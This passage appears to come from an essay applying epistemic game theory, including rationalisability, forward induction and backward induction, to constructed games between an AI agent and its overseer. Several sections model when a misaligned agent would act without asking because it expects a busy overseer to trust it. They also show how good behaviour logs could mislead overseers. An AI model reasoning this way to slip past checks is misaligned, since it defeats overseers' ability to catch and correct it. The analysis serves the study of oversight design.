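Every version chooses a best response and is right about what each version of the other player would do, so this is a Bayesian equilibrium. But the agent that acts is certain that it faces the overseer that trusts, while that overseer assigns probability zero to the acting agent. No common prior that gives the acting agent positive probability could produce both beliefs.

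A common prior over full types is a strong assumption, because it implies that players cannot "agree to disagree": they cannot commonly know that they assign different probabilities to the same event about preferences. Battigalli and Siniscalchi recommend against requiring it unless there is a reason to in the application. They distinguish it from a common prior over preferences alone, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, and which an analyst can impose through Δ. The four cases need neither kind of prior, since they specify only whether a probability is above or below one half.

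An AI agent and its overseer are unlikely to share a prior over full types, since the agent formed its expectations in training and the overseer did so at work. Errors in the finer details of the beliefs the analyst assigns them can also matter. Battigalli and Siniscalchi note in the 2007 article that Bayesian equilibria are very sensitive to exactly how higher-order beliefs are specified, and that modellers can seldom specify them in a way that isn't arbitrary.

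### Complete belief hierarchies

An analyst who does know the players' beliefs about preferences at every level can use the related concept of interim correlated rationalizability (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007). The analyst starts from a full hierarchy of beliefs about whatever determines the payoffs, then deletes the choices that are not best responses for a player with that hierarchy. "Interim" means that players have learned their own type but not the other's. "Correlated" means that a player may think the other's choice goes together with some unknown fact, even one that the other player cannot observe.

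A betting game in *Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information* (Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2008) shows why that matters. Two players, Ann and Bob, each decide whether to bet on an event that both think is 50% likely. Placing a bet costs 4. If both bet, the loser pays the winner 12, so the winner is up 8 and the loser is down 16. If Ann thinks Bob's decision is unrelated to the event, she expects to lose 4 by betting, whatever he does. But if she thinks Bob bets exactly when she would win, she expects to gain ½ × 8 − ½ × 4 = 2, so she should bet.

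Bob can't see how the event will turn out, so Ann's belief that his choice is correlated with it looks odd. One could require her to treat his choice as independent of the event once she has taken his type into account. But whether betting is rational would then depend on how the analyst models the same beliefs. Betting is irrational in a model with one type of each player, but it can be rational in a model with two types of each, all holding the same beliefs about the odds at every level. It can be rational there because Ann can connect the event with Bob's type and Bob's type with his choice. The correlated version, which drops the independence requirement, gives the same answer in both models. Dekel and colleagues prove that, in general, two types with the same hierarchy of beliefs have the same surviving choices, however the analyst sets up the model.

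Interim correlated rationalisability is in effect Δ-rationalisability with restrictions that specify the whole hierarchy of beliefs. If everyone knew that the overseer was busy and put the chance of misalignment at exactly 80%, the two concepts would allow the same choices. If everyone knew only that this probability was above one half, many hierarchies would be possible, and Δ-rationalisability would keep every choice that any of them allowed.

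The puzzle about correlation doesn't arise in the checking game, because each preference that one player doesn't know is known to the other. It would arise if the payoffs also depended on something neither player knew, such as whether anyone will need the deleted records.

### Doubts about preferences and doubts about rationality

An agent that acts when it should have asked may have wanted something else or made a mistake. *Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information* (Liu, 2018) shows that these two explanations can be interchangeable. The three concepts in the title refine rationalisability for cautious players, who never completely rule out any choice the other player might make. This caution conflicts with believing that the other player is rational, since some of those choices are irrational.

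In one of Liu's examples, a player gets 3 from option C, 2 from D and 1 from E, whatever the opponent does. A cautious opponent must still allow for D and E. Liu explains this by letting the opponent suspect that the player has different payoffs, which make D or E the best choice, whereas the usual explanation is that the player might choose one of them by mistake. The opponent treats these alternative payoffs as infinitely less likely than the original ones, but not as impossible. For two-player, one-step games, Liu proves that suitable conditions on such beliefs yield exactly the same choices as each of the three original concepts. Someone who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell whether a player doubted the other's rationality or was unsure of the other's preferences.

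In the checking game, an overseer that is confident the agent is aligned will trust it only if the overseer is also confident that an aligned agent will do what it prefers. Suppose the overseer is 90% sure that the agent is aligned, but thinks that half of aligned agents would act by mistake and that every misaligned agent would act on purpose. It then puts the chance that the agent acts at 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 = 0.55. Its expected payoff is 0.9 from trusting and 1 from checking, so it checks.

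### Where the restrictions come from

One objection is that the analyst chooses the restrictions on beliefs. In the checking game, one restriction left asking as the misaligned agent's only rationalisable choice and another left acting as the only one, though the payoffs were the same. An analyst who wanted either conclusion could have picked beliefs that led to it.

Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, discuss the same problem for level-k thinking, a related theory. A level-1 player responds to some fixed guess about the other player's behaviour, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. The initial guess makes the predictions sharper, but Schipper and Zhou call it "necessarily ad hoc" because the theory doesn't explain it. They also point out that for any rationalisable choice there is a guess that justifies it at level 1. The theory therefore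 makes sharper predictions than rationalisability only if the analyst commits to the guess before looking at the behaviour.

Belief restrictions are at least as flexible. Liu uses them to reproduce the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k thinking. Each player has a numbered type and believes that the other's number is lower, with given probabilities, and that a player of type 0 chooses at random. The players can reason without limit, but a player of type k never needs more than k steps. In almost all one-step games, the surviving choices are those of the cognitive hierarchy model. Since restrictions can make players who reason without limit behave like players who can't, an observer can't treat a good fit with the behaviour as evidence that the restrictions are true.

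The restrictions need support from outside the game, which overseers and developers can sometimes provide. An organisation can publish its review policy, including who does the checking and what they are rewarded for. Evidence that reviewers gain by checking is stronger support than a promise to check, because it concerns their preferences, and publishing it helps to make the belief common. A developer can publish what it trained an agent to do. This gives the overseer some reason to expect an aligned agent, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the agent may have learned something else.

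Shared beliefs can also come from track records. In an example from the 2003 article, Battigalli and Siniscalchi imagine large populations of players matched at random over many games, with public statistics on the players' types and on how each game ended. It would be reasonable to restrict everyone's initial beliefs to fit those statistics. But an overseer's logs record what agents did and seldom what they wanted. One of the article's results linking such statistics to equilibrium can fail when the public record covers only actions.

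The checking game shows how a record of good behaviour could mislead. As long as agents think most overseers are diligent, aligned and misaligned agents both ask. A thousand logged requests are then equally likely from either kind, so they should not change anyone's estimate of how many agents are aligned. But if busy overseers take the log as proof of alignment, and agents learn both this and that their overseers are busy, the game moves from the second case to the third and misaligned agents will act.

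The objection applies at least as strongly to the usual alternative. A Bayesian model with one type for each preference also restricts beliefs, because it assumes common knowledge of what each type would do, but this assumption is left implicit. Δ-rationalisability at least requires the analyst to state the restrictions, so anyone can vary them and check whether the conclusion still holds.

In the checking game, two probabilities are enough to do this: the probability the misaligned agent assigns to the overseer being diligent, and the probability a busy overseer assigns to the agent being misaligned. Suppose the players' only common belief about these probabilities is that each lies on a particular side of one half.

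| Agent's probability of a diligent overseer | Busy overseer's probability of a misaligned agent | What the misaligned agent can do | What the busy overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | Any | Ask | Trust |
| Below ½ | Below ½ | Act | Trust |
| Below ½ | Above ½ | Ask or act | Check or trust |

The third case therefore still holds if not everyone knows that the overseer is busy, as long as the agent assigns this a probability above one half. An overseer could often work out whether a misaligned agent would ask without knowing either probability exactly, but the overseer and the agent would each have to be right about what the other believes.

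The boundary at one half depends on the invented payoffs. If a misaligned agent lost 5 instead of 1 when a check caught it acting, its expected payoff from acting would be 3 − 8q, where q is the chance of a check, and it would ask whenever it thought a check more than 25% likely. A heavier penalty therefore lets the agent be less confident that its overseer is diligent and still ask. But if the agent is certain that its overseer is busy and will trust it, it expects no check and acts however large the penalty is.

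## From single choices to plans

In the checking game, the agent and the overseer each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. But agents usually work through a task in steps, and an overseer may see one step before responding to the next. The overseer then has to decide what the early steps reveal about the later ones, and the agent has to allow for this when it plans.

### The hand-back game

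The hand-back game is a second constructed example. An agent is moving records to a new system. It can hand the task back to the overseer, which ends the game, or it can continue. If it continues, the overseer sees this, and the two then choose file formats at the same time. The agent chooses A1 or A2 and the overseer chooses O1 or O2. The work is useless unless the formats match, but the agent prefers the first format and the overseer prefers the second. Everyone knows the payoffs, so each player has only one preference type. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

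| | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand back | 2 | 2 |
| Continue, then A1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Continue, then A2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The table omits the overseer's payoff after a hand-back because the overseer then has nothing left to choose.

If the agent thinks O1 has probability q, its expected payoff is 3q from A1 and 1 − q from A2. Once it has continued, A1 is a best response when q is at least ¼. But continuing and then choosing A1 is better than handing back only when q is above ⅔. Continuing and then choosing A2 never gives more than 1, so handing back strictly dominates it. If the overseer thinks A1 has probability p, its expected payoff is p from O1 and 3(1 − p) from O2, so O1 is a best response when p is at least ¾.

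An agent that intends to hand the task back will make only one move, but whether that move is sensible depends on what continuing would have been worth, and so on which format the agent would then have chosen. A plan therefore has to cover points that the agent intends never to reach. The agent has four possible plans here, because it can combine either first move with either format. The two plans that begin with handing the task back, one with A1 and one with A2, would look the same to an observer.

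### Plans as beliefs

Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, distinguish a player's plan, which is what it believes it would do at each point in the game, from its behaviour, which is what it would actually do. Most epistemic models assume that players always do what they planned. In such a model, an overseer that sees an unexpected move can't believe that the agent planned something else and slipped.

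A player also needs more than one belief, because it learns things as the game goes on. Battigalli and De Vito give each player a conditional probability system, which specifies a belief for every point the game might reach, including points the player is sure it won't. The chain rule ties these beliefs together. Let C be what the player knows at one point, D what it knows at a later point, and E any event that can happen only if D does. Then:

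μ(E | C) = μ(E | D) × μ(D | C)

Suppose the overseer initially gives a 60% probability to the agent handing back, 32% to it continuing and choosing A1, and 8% to it continuing and choosing A2. If the agent continues, the overseer must give A1 a probability of 0.32 ÷ 0.40 = 80%, and it chooses O1. But if the overseer was certain of a hand-back, μ(D | C) is zero, and the equation holds whatever the overseer now believes about the format. Battigalli and De Vito call the first kind of change updating, which the chain rule determines, and the second kind revising, which it leaves open.

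A player plans optimally by working backwards. It finds its best choice at the last step given its beliefs there, then holds that choice fixed when evaluating the step before. An agent that gives O1 a probability of 80% would choose A1, so continuing is worth 2.4 and it plans to continue. At 50%, it would still choose A1, but continuing is worth only 1.5, so it plans to hand back. At 10%, it would choose A2 and continuing is worth 0.9, so it also plans to hand back.

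This works only if the agent's own moves don't change its beliefs about the overseer. Suppose the agent gives O1 a probability of 80% now but expects to give it only 20% after continuing. It foresees that it would then choose A2, which by its present belief is worth 0.2, so it hands back. Yet by that same belief, continuing and choosing A1 would be worth 2.4. It would like to bind its later self to A1 and can't. Battigalli and De Vito exclude such cases by requiring a player's beliefs about others to be independent of what the player itself does. The overseer may still react to the agent's move, because the agent's belief is about the rule the overseer follows, and the agent learns nothing about that rule by moving. (An overseer that can see the plan itself is a different matter.)

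A player is consistent if its behaviour matches its plan, and rational if it plans optimally and is consistent. An agent that is sure of O2, plans to hand back, and then continues because of a software fault has planned optimally but is not rational. This sense of "rational" is stricter than the usual one in games with several moves, because it requires a best choice even at points that the player's own earlier moves rule out.

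### Slips and intentions

Suppose the overseer is certain that the agent will hand the task back, but the agent continues. The overseer might conclude that the agent continued by mistake. If it thought the agent had planned to hand back because the agent expected O2, it would now expect A2, the format an agent with that expectation would choose. Or the overseer might conclude that the agent meant to continue. It would then expect A1, because no rational agent continues in order to choose A2.

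*Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) points out that players cannot always meet the natural requirement to keep believing in each other's rationality, at every level, whatever happens. In some games, a player can make a move that no rational player would make while believing the other player rational. Game theorists have therefore looked for weaker requirements that players can always meet.

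The weakest is common initial belief in rationality, which applies only at the start and lets a surprised player believe anything. In the hand-back game, it rules out continuing with A2 and nothing else.

Under belief in future rationality, each player believes at every point that the other will choose rationally from then on, whatever it has done so far. Each also believes that the other believes this, and so on at every level. Battigalli and De Vito express the same idea in terms of plans, using two conditions. The first is that each player plans optimally. The second, which they call belief in continuation consistency, is that each player believes at every point that the other will follow its plan from there on, even if it has already departed from it. Both conditions concern only how players think, so no move can refute them and the players can keep believing in them throughout.

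Strong belief in rationality also covers past moves where possible. A player strongly believes a claim if it is certain of the claim at every point in the game that doesn't contradict it. An overseer that strongly believes the agent is rational treats each of the agent's moves as deliberate for as long as some rational plan would explain them. Under common strong belief in rationality, the overseer also tries to explain the moves as those of a rational agent that strongly believes the overseer is rational, and so on. It adopts the highest level that fits what it has seen.

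Unlike ordinary certainty, strong belief in a claim does not always extend to what the claim implies. Suppose an overseer is certain at the start that the agent will hand back, but would expect A2 if the agent continued. The overseer strongly believes that the agent will hand back, since continuing contradicts that claim and so ends the requirement to believe it. It does not strongly believe the weaker claim that the agent will either hand back or continue with A1. Continuing is compatible with the weaker claim, so the overseer would have to keep believing it and expect A1 rather than A2.

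### Backwards rationalisability

Each requirement has its own deletion procedure. The one for belief in future rationality is backwards rationalisability, which Andrés Perea and Antonio Penta proposed independently. Schipper and Zhou suggest that "continuation-game rationalizability" would have been a better name, because the procedure treats the rest of the game as a game in its own right.

Start with all strategies. In each round, keep a player's strategy only if some system of conditional beliefs μ meets two conditions:

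1. The strategy is a best response to μ at every point.
2. At every point h, μ gives probability 1 to strategies of the other player that, from h onwards, agree with some strategy that survived the previous round.

The second condition applies even if none of the surviving strategies could have led to h.

In the hand-back game, the first round removes the plan to continue with A2. The plans to hand back and otherwise choose A1 or A2 both survive, since an agent that thinks the overseer's two choices equally likely would choose A1 if it continued, and one that expects O2 would choose A2. Both of the overseer's choices survive too. In the second round, the overseer has to predict what the agent will do now that it has continued. The overseer may expect A2 and choose O2, because A2 is what the surviving plan to hand back and otherwise choose A2 prescribes from that point on. The procedure therefore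 stops, and the agent can hand back or continue with A1, while the overseer can choose either format.

Battigalli and De Vito prove that each player follows a backwards rationalisable strategy if the players plan optimally, believe in continuation consistency, fully believe at every level that both these conditions hold, and carry out their plans. Each further level of belief accounts for one more round of deletion, as in ordinary rationalisability, but here a player need only expect the other's future moves to match a surviving strategy, whatever the other has done so far. Conversely, in a model that contains every possible system of beliefs, every surviving strategy can occur under these conditions.

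### Strong rationalisability

The other procedure goes back to Pearce's 1984 article, where it appears under the name extensive-form rationalisability. Strong rationalisability is the newer name. It has the same first condition, but the second becomes:

If Oₘ ∩ O(h) ≠ ∅, then μ(Oₘ | h) = 1, for every earlier round m

Here Oₘ is the set of the overseer's strategies that survived round m, and O(h) is the set of its strategies that allow play to reach h. The same rule, with the roles exchanged, applies to the overseer's beliefs about the agent. Each player must therefore explain what it has seen using strategies of the other player that survived as many rounds as possible.

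In the hand-back game, this removes everything except one strategy for each player:

1. Continuing with A2 goes first, because no rational agent would do it.
2. If the agent continues, the only surviving plan that explains this is to continue with A1. An overseer that strongly believes the agent rational expects A1, so O2 goes.
3. An agent that believes all this of the overseer is certain of O1. Continuing now gives it 3 and handing back gives it 2, so handing back goes.

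The agent continues, chooses A1 and gets 3, while the overseer gets 1. The agent never hands back, but having the option to do so determines the result. Without that option, both formats would be rationalisable for both players. When the agent gives up a certain 2, an overseer that believes the agent is rational can infer that it expects more than 2, which only A1 can provide.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, supplied the epistemic foundation by proving that rational players with common strong belief in rationality play strongly rationalisable strategies, and that every such strategy can occur under those assumptions. Battigalli and De Vito prove the result again in their framework, where it also holds if the players always assume that moves follow plans and strongly believe that the planning is optimal. This second version makes explicit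 an assumption that was implicit in the older models, that an unexpected move reveals an unexpected plan.

The theorem needs a model that contains every possible system of beliefs, because the overseer asks whether any rational agent could have continued, and the answer may change if the model leaves some agents out. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) drops this requirement and finds that common strong belief in rationality then leads to Δ-rationalisability, the procedure with belief restrictions, in its version for games with several moves. Suppose the shared belief is that agents always start out certain of O2, perhaps because overseers have always insisted on the second format. No rational agent would then continue. An overseer that saw one continue could not explain the move as rational, so it could choose either format, and the agent would hand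 the task back. The conclusion that the agent continues therefore depends on the overseer being willing to suppose that the agent expected O1.

Even without such a restriction, it isn't obvious that the overseer should look for a rational explanation. Suppose it believed the agent planned to hand back, and to choose A2 if it didn't. When the agent doesn't hand back, the simplest explanation is that it departed from this plan once and will still choose A2. To expect A1, the overseer has to assume it was wrong about both parts of the plan. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) discusses a game of this kind and favours the more complicated explanation, because under the simple one the player follows a strictly dominated strategy. That is a good reason only if agents seldom make mistakes.

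### Where the procedures disagree

Both procedures also have versions that use dominance instead of beliefs, which show how the two differ. Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, keeps a separate list of strategies for each point in the game. If a strategy is strictly dominated at some point, the backward version removes it from the lists for that point and every earlier one. The version for strong rationalisability, due to Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson, removes it from every list, including the later ones. At the start of the game, handing back dominates continuing with A2. The backward version doesn't carry that deletion forward, so A2 remains on the list at the second step and can justify O2. The Shimoji and Watson version does, so only A1 remains there, O1 dominates O2, and continuing then dominates handing back.

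In *Belief in the opponents' future rationality*, Perea (2014) shows that the backward version selects exactly the strategies a player can rationally choose under common belief in future rationality.

In the hand-back game, strong rationalisability excludes more, but this isn't always so. In an example from Perea's 2010 article, with the agent and the overseer as the players, the agent can stop and get 3 while the overseer gets 0. If it goes on, they choose at the same time:

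| | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| d | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

The overseer would never choose g, which gives it 0 whatever the agent does. If the overseer won't choose g, the agent can't get more than 2 by going on, so it stops under either concept. The concepts differ on what the overseer would do if the agent went on. Under belief in future rationality, the overseer treats the move as a slip. It still thinks the agent expects it to avoid g, so it expects the agent to choose c and chooses e itself. Under strong belief, the overseer looks for a way to explain the move as rational. Going on is rational only if the agent gives g a probability of at least ⅔ and intends to choose d, so the overseer expects d and chooses f.

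To keep believing that the agent is rational, the overseer has to conclude that the agent thinks the overseer is irrational. Strong belief therefore doesn't ensure that each player always believes the other reasons as it does, while common belief in future rationality does. If stopping gave the agent 5 instead of 3, going on would be irrational whatever the agent believed. Strong belief would then not restrict how the overseer explains the agent's choice to go on, so it would allow both e and f, whereas belief in future rationality would still allow only e.

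Perea conjectured that belief in future rationality allows every outcome that strong rationalisability allows, even though the two concepts may allow different strategies. Battigalli and De Vito report that one can prove a similar result for their version of backwards rationalisability by building on work by Jing Chen and Silvio Micali.

Each procedure is sensitive to something that seems as if it shouldn't matter, which for strong rationalisability is the order of deletion. If the first round in Perea's example removes only g and leaves c for later, then c dominates d at the second step, d and f go next, and the overseer ends up with e instead of f. The procedure ranks strategies by how many rounds they survive, so a different order of deletion would give a different ranking. This matters because a surprised player looks for the highest-ranking explanation.

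Under belief in future rationality, the timing of unobserved moves can change the prediction. In the larger checking game, the overseer never audits, because an audit is worthwhile only if the agent stalls, and a rational agent doesn't stall. Suppose the agent now chooses a minute before the overseer, which still can't see the choice. Because the agent's choice is in the past, belief in future rationality no longer requires the overseer to think it was rational, so an audit becomes possible, even though neither player's information has changed. An analyst who uses this concept therefore has to know when each side commits as well as what it can see. Strong rationalisability gives the same answer for either timing.

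### The dispute over backward induction

The same disagreement about surprises lies behind a long dispute over games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Backward induction solves such a game from the end. The standard example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. In this three-move version, the payoffs are those of Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, with the agent and the overseer as the players:

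| Point | Who moves | Payoffs to agent and overseer if that player stops |
|---|---|---|
| First | Agent | 2, 1 |
| Second | Overseer | 1, 4 |
| Third | Agent | 4, 3 |

If the agent passes at the third point, it gets 3 and the overseer gets 6. The agent would therefore stop there. Expecting this, the overseer would stop at the second point and take 4 instead of 3. Expecting that, the agent stops at once and takes 2 instead of 1, although both would do better if play continued until the agent stopped at the third point.

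The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what this argument needs:

1. Both players are rational.
2. The overseer knows that the agent is rational.
3. The agent knows that the overseer is rational.
4. The agent knows that the overseer knows that the agent is rational.

A problem arises when the overseer also knows what the agent knows, because it can then work out that the agent will stop at once. If the agent passes instead, the overseer can't accept that it now has a move without giving up some of this knowledge. Philip Reny and Cristina Bicchieri concluded that common knowledge of rationality breaks down at exactly the points the argument relies on. Reny later argued that it can hold throughout a game only if backward induction reaches every point, which is true only of trivial games.

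Robert Aumann answers that the players need this knowledge only at the start. His theorem, in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), assumes it is then common knowledge that each player would choose rationally at every point, including points that everyone knows they won't reach. He calls this substantive rationality. On this view, the players are considering what the overseer would do at the second point, so it doesn't matter that they would lose this knowledge if play got there. Capretta proved the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, so the derivation is not in doubt. The dispute is over which beliefs the players should use to judge a choice at a point they don't expect to reach.

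Robert Stalnaker holds that a choice at a given point should be judged by the beliefs the player would have on arriving there. The encyclopedia illustrates his objection with a game that Joseph Halpern devised, in which both players want the same outcome. With payoffs chosen for illustration, both get 2 if the agent stops at the first point, 1 if the overseer stops at the second, 0 if the agent stops at the third, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, nobody stops. But suppose both players know that the agent will stop at once, that the overseer would stop if it got the chance, and that the agent would pass at the third point. The agent is rational to stop, since passing would give it only 1. The overseer's plan to stop looks irrational, since it knows that the agent would pass at the third point and both would get 3. But if the agent passed at the first point, the overseer would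 be surprised and might doubt that the agent would pass again. If it then thought the agent more than ⅔ likely to stop at the third point, it would do better to stop and take 1.

Each player is then rational at every point, given the beliefs it would have there, and everyone knows this, yet the agent stops at once. This case can't arise under Aumann's definition, because the overseer's choice has to be rational given what it knew at the start, and it knew then that the agent would finish. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* puts both readings of "if the player were to reach this point" into one formal model and shows that Aumann's theorem holds under one and Stalnaker's counterexample under the other.

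In his 1998 article, Aumann shows that play in the centipede game ends at the first point even without the disputed assumption. It is enough that, at the start, the players commonly know that each will choose rationally at every point they actually reach. The last point that play could reach under this assumption can't be the third, because the overseer would know that the agent was going to stop there and would have done better to stop at the second. It can't be the second either, because the agent would have done better to stop at the first. The proof doesn't depend on what anyone would do at a point that play doesn't reach. But it doesn't work for every game. In Halpern's game, play ends at the first point, so the assumption doesn't require the overseer's intention at the second to be rational.

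Binmore, who questioned backward induction in 1987, considers it generally accepted that rational players might abandon their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. Common knowledge of rationality therefore needs an added assumption about how players respond to surprises. *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, by Balkenborg and Winter, identifies one that is just strong enough to yield backward induction in Aumann's framework when a separate decision-maker acts at each point. Each must know that those who act later are rational, but need not know this about those who act earlier. Battigalli and De Vito's version uses optimal planning and belief in continuation consistency. If these hold and the players fully believe in them at every level, everyone plans by backward induction in any game of perfect information where no player is indifferent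 between outcomes it has to choose between.

In the same class of games, common strong belief in rationality leads to the same moves, though not always to the same plans for points that play never reaches. In Halpern's game, an overseer that saw the agent pass would conclude that the agent means to finish the task, because that is the only rational explanation. The overseer would therefore pass, and an agent that foresaw this would pass at the first point. The result is the same if the overseer treats surprises as slips, because it then expects the agent to make no further mistakes. The agent stops at once only if a surprise could make the overseer doubt that the agent will choose rationally later.

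In games of perfect information, an observer can often predict the moves without knowing how the overseer would explain an unexpected move. In the hand-back game, where the two sides choose formats at the same time, the prediction depends on that explanation. If the overseer treats continuing as a slip, it may choose O2, and an agent that expects this will hand the task back. If the overseer treats continuing as deliberate, it chooses O1, and an agent that expects this will keep the task.

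One objection in the encyclopedia is that ignoring the past becomes less reasonable as deviations accumulate. In a long centipede game, an overseer that had watched the agent pass ten times would have to treat every pass as a separate slip and still expect the agent to stop at its next move.

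## What the overseer concludes from an unexpected move

Everyone knew the payoffs in the hand-back game, so an overseer that saw the agent continue could attribute the move to a mistake or to the agent's expectations, but not to its preferences. When the agent's preferences are private, the overseer can also conclude that it had misjudged them.

Suppose the agent has one of two preference types. The format-1 agent has the same payoffs as before. The format-2 agent prefers the second format, as the overseer does.

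| What happens | Format-1 agent gets | Format-2 agent gets | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hands back | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It continues, A1 meets O1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| It continues, A2 meets O2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| It continues, the formats differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players commonly believe that the overseer gives the format-1 agent a probability of at least 0.9. Suppose the overseer also thinks that a format-1 agent expects O2 and will therefore hand the task back. If the agent continues, the overseer has several ways to explain it:

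| What the overseer changes its mind about | Its new explanation | Format it now expects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's preferences | A format-2 agent continued on purpose | A2 |
| The agent's expectations | A format-1 agent expected O1 | A1 |
| Whether the agent acted as it intended | A format-1 agent that expects O2 slipped | A2 |
| Whether the agent plans sensibly | The agent had a bad plan | A1 or A2 |

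In both of the last two rows, the overseer gives up the belief that the agent is rational, since a rational agent both plans optimally and does what it planned. Battigalli and De Vito point out that when no rational plan could explain a move, strong belief in rationality doesn't settle which of these two beliefs to keep.

Before it moves, the agent has to predict how the overseer will explain the move. A format-1 agent gains by continuing only if it thinks O1 is more than ⅔ likely. It will continue if it expects the overseer to revise its view of what the agent expects, and hand back if it expects the overseer to revise its view of what the agent prefers.

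### A belief that lasts and a belief that holds only at the start

Strong Δ-rationalisability adds restrictions on players' beliefs to strong rationalisability. It deletes pairs of a preference type and a strategy, as in one-step games, and only permitted beliefs can justify a strategy. A surprised player still adopts the highest-level explanation that fits what it has seen, but in Battigalli and Siniscalchi's account each level includes the restrictions as well as rationality.

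A restriction can limit beliefs at every point or only at the start. This is separate from whether the players commonly believe that the restriction holds. Battigalli and Prestipino (2013), in *Transparent Restrictions on Beliefs and Forward-Induction Reasoning in Games with Asymmetric Information*, call a restriction transparent if it holds and there is common belief in it at every point. A restriction on starting beliefs alone can be transparent, because everyone can go on believing that the overseer began at 90% even after it has moved to 10%.

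First suppose that the overseer's probability of a format-1 agent must be at least 0.9 at the start and also after the agent continues:

1. Handing back gives either agent 2. Continuing with A2 gives the format-1 agent at most 1, and continuing with A1 gives the format-2 agent at most 1, so both of these go. The overseer can still choose either format, because nothing yet tells it which format each agent would use.
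2. If the agent continues, the overseer now expects A1 from a format-1 agent and A2 from a format-2 agent. It must therefore give A1 a probability of at least 0.9. O1 is worth at least 0.9 to it and O2 at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so O2 goes.
3. Both agents are now certain of O1. The format-1 agent gets 3 by continuing and 2 by handing back, so it continues. The format-2 agent would get at most 1 by continuing, so it hands back.

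By the end, only a format-1 agent continues. Seeing the agent continue raises the overseer's probability of that type to 1, which the restriction permits.

Suppose now that the restriction applies only at the start. The first round is the same, but the second removes nothing. The overseer may have begun by assigning probability 0.9 to a format-1 agent that hands back and 0.1 to a format-2 agent that continues. If the agent then continues, the chain rule makes the overseer certain that it faces a format-2 agent, so it chooses O2. The overseer could also have expected the format-1 agent to continue, in which case it chooses O1. In the third round, a format-1 agent continues if it expects O1 and hands back if it expects O2, while a format-2 agent does the opposite. The procedure stops with all these choices still possible.

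The lasting restriction is about preferences, but it also limits what the overseer can expect the agent to do. Let a be the probability, in the overseer's initial belief, that a format-1 agent would continue, and b the same probability for a format-2 agent. If the overseer starts at exactly 0.9 and the agent continues, its new probability of a format-1 agent is:

0.9a ÷ (0.9a + 0.1b)

This is at least 0.9 only if a is at least as large as b. So after the agent continues, the overseer can remain at least 90% confident that it is a format-1 agent only if it thought a format-1 agent was at least as likely to continue as a format-2 agent. That assumption might be reasonable, but evidence about what agents want doesn't establish it.

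An initial belief about preferences is the safer assumption for an analyst to add. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that restricting initial beliefs in this way always leaves each preference type with at least one strategy, as in one-step games. Battigalli and Catonini (2026), in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning*, prove that it also never allows a course of play that strong rationalisability rules out. In the two-type game, the initial 90% belief neither adds nor removes any possible course of play.

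Neither guarantee covers the lasting restriction. If it were also a shared belief that agents are certain of O2, only a format-2 agent would continue. After seeing the agent continue, the overseer would have to be certain that it was a format-2 agent and at least 90% sure that it was a format-1 agent, so no permitted belief would remain.

Even an initial belief about preferences can change how a player explains a surprise. In an example from Battigalli and Catonini, a sender of type x, y or z sends a left or a right message to a receiver, and every type ends up sending the left one. With no restriction on beliefs, the procedure rules out the right message for x, then for y, and last for z, so a receiver that saw the right message would conclude that the sender is z. If the receiver starts out certain that the sender is z, the procedure rules out the right message for z before y. The receiver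 would then conclude that the sender is y, a type it had initially ruled out, and respond differently. So an observer who knows the overseer's initial belief about the agent can't assume that the overseer's explanation of a surprise will fit that belief.

### When two beliefs cannot both survive

Catonini (2018), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, studies surprises that force a player to choose between believing that the other is rational and believing that the other held a particular expectation. In the main example, Ann can try to bribe Bob, a public officer. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she tries and Bob reports her, she gets −2 and he gets 0. If he accepts, she can go through with her plan, which gives each of them 1, or repent and go to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and him −3.

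Suppose the shared belief is that Ann is certain Bob would report her. A rational Ann with this belief doesn't offer a bribe. If she offers one anyway, Bob has to drop one of two beliefs:

- If he still believes that she expected a report, he concludes that she is irrational. An irrational Ann might repent, so he can justify reporting her. Ann can foresee this and has good reason not to offer the bribe.
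- If he still believes that she is rational, he concludes that she didn't expect a report. A rational Ann would go through with her plan, so he accepts. If Ann foresees this, she can't be certain of a report, and the shared belief collapses.

Strong Δ-rationalisability gives priority to the belief about expectations, as in the first case, whereas Catonini's selective rationalisability gives priority to rationality. Selective rationalisability first applies strong rationalisability in full, without the restrictions. It then applies the restrictions to the strategies that remain, while requiring players to keep every level of belief in rationality that fits what they have seen.

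Catonini thinks the source of the shared belief should decide which procedure to use. If everyone expects a report because of a social convention that always holds, Bob has reason to trust the convention over Ann's rationality. If Bob has merely announced that he would report her, and officers don't have a reputation for being incorruptible, the more likely explanation for her unexpected move is that she didn't take him seriously. An overseer's policy resembles a convention if overseers have enforced it many times, but it is closer to Bob's announcement if it is just a sentence in a new agent's instructions.

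Catonini shows that giving priority to rationality can keep restrictions that the other ordering rejects, so it does not always leave fewer outcomes. In another of the paper's games, the two orderings lead to different outcomes from the same payoffs and restrictions. Ann can end the game at once, with 4 for her and 6 for Bob, or let Bob choose between ending it with 5 each and playing on. If Bob thinks Ann would explain his playing on by giving priority to the restrictions, he would play on. Ann foresees this and ends the game at once. If he thinks she would give priority to rationality, he would take the 5, so she lets him choose.

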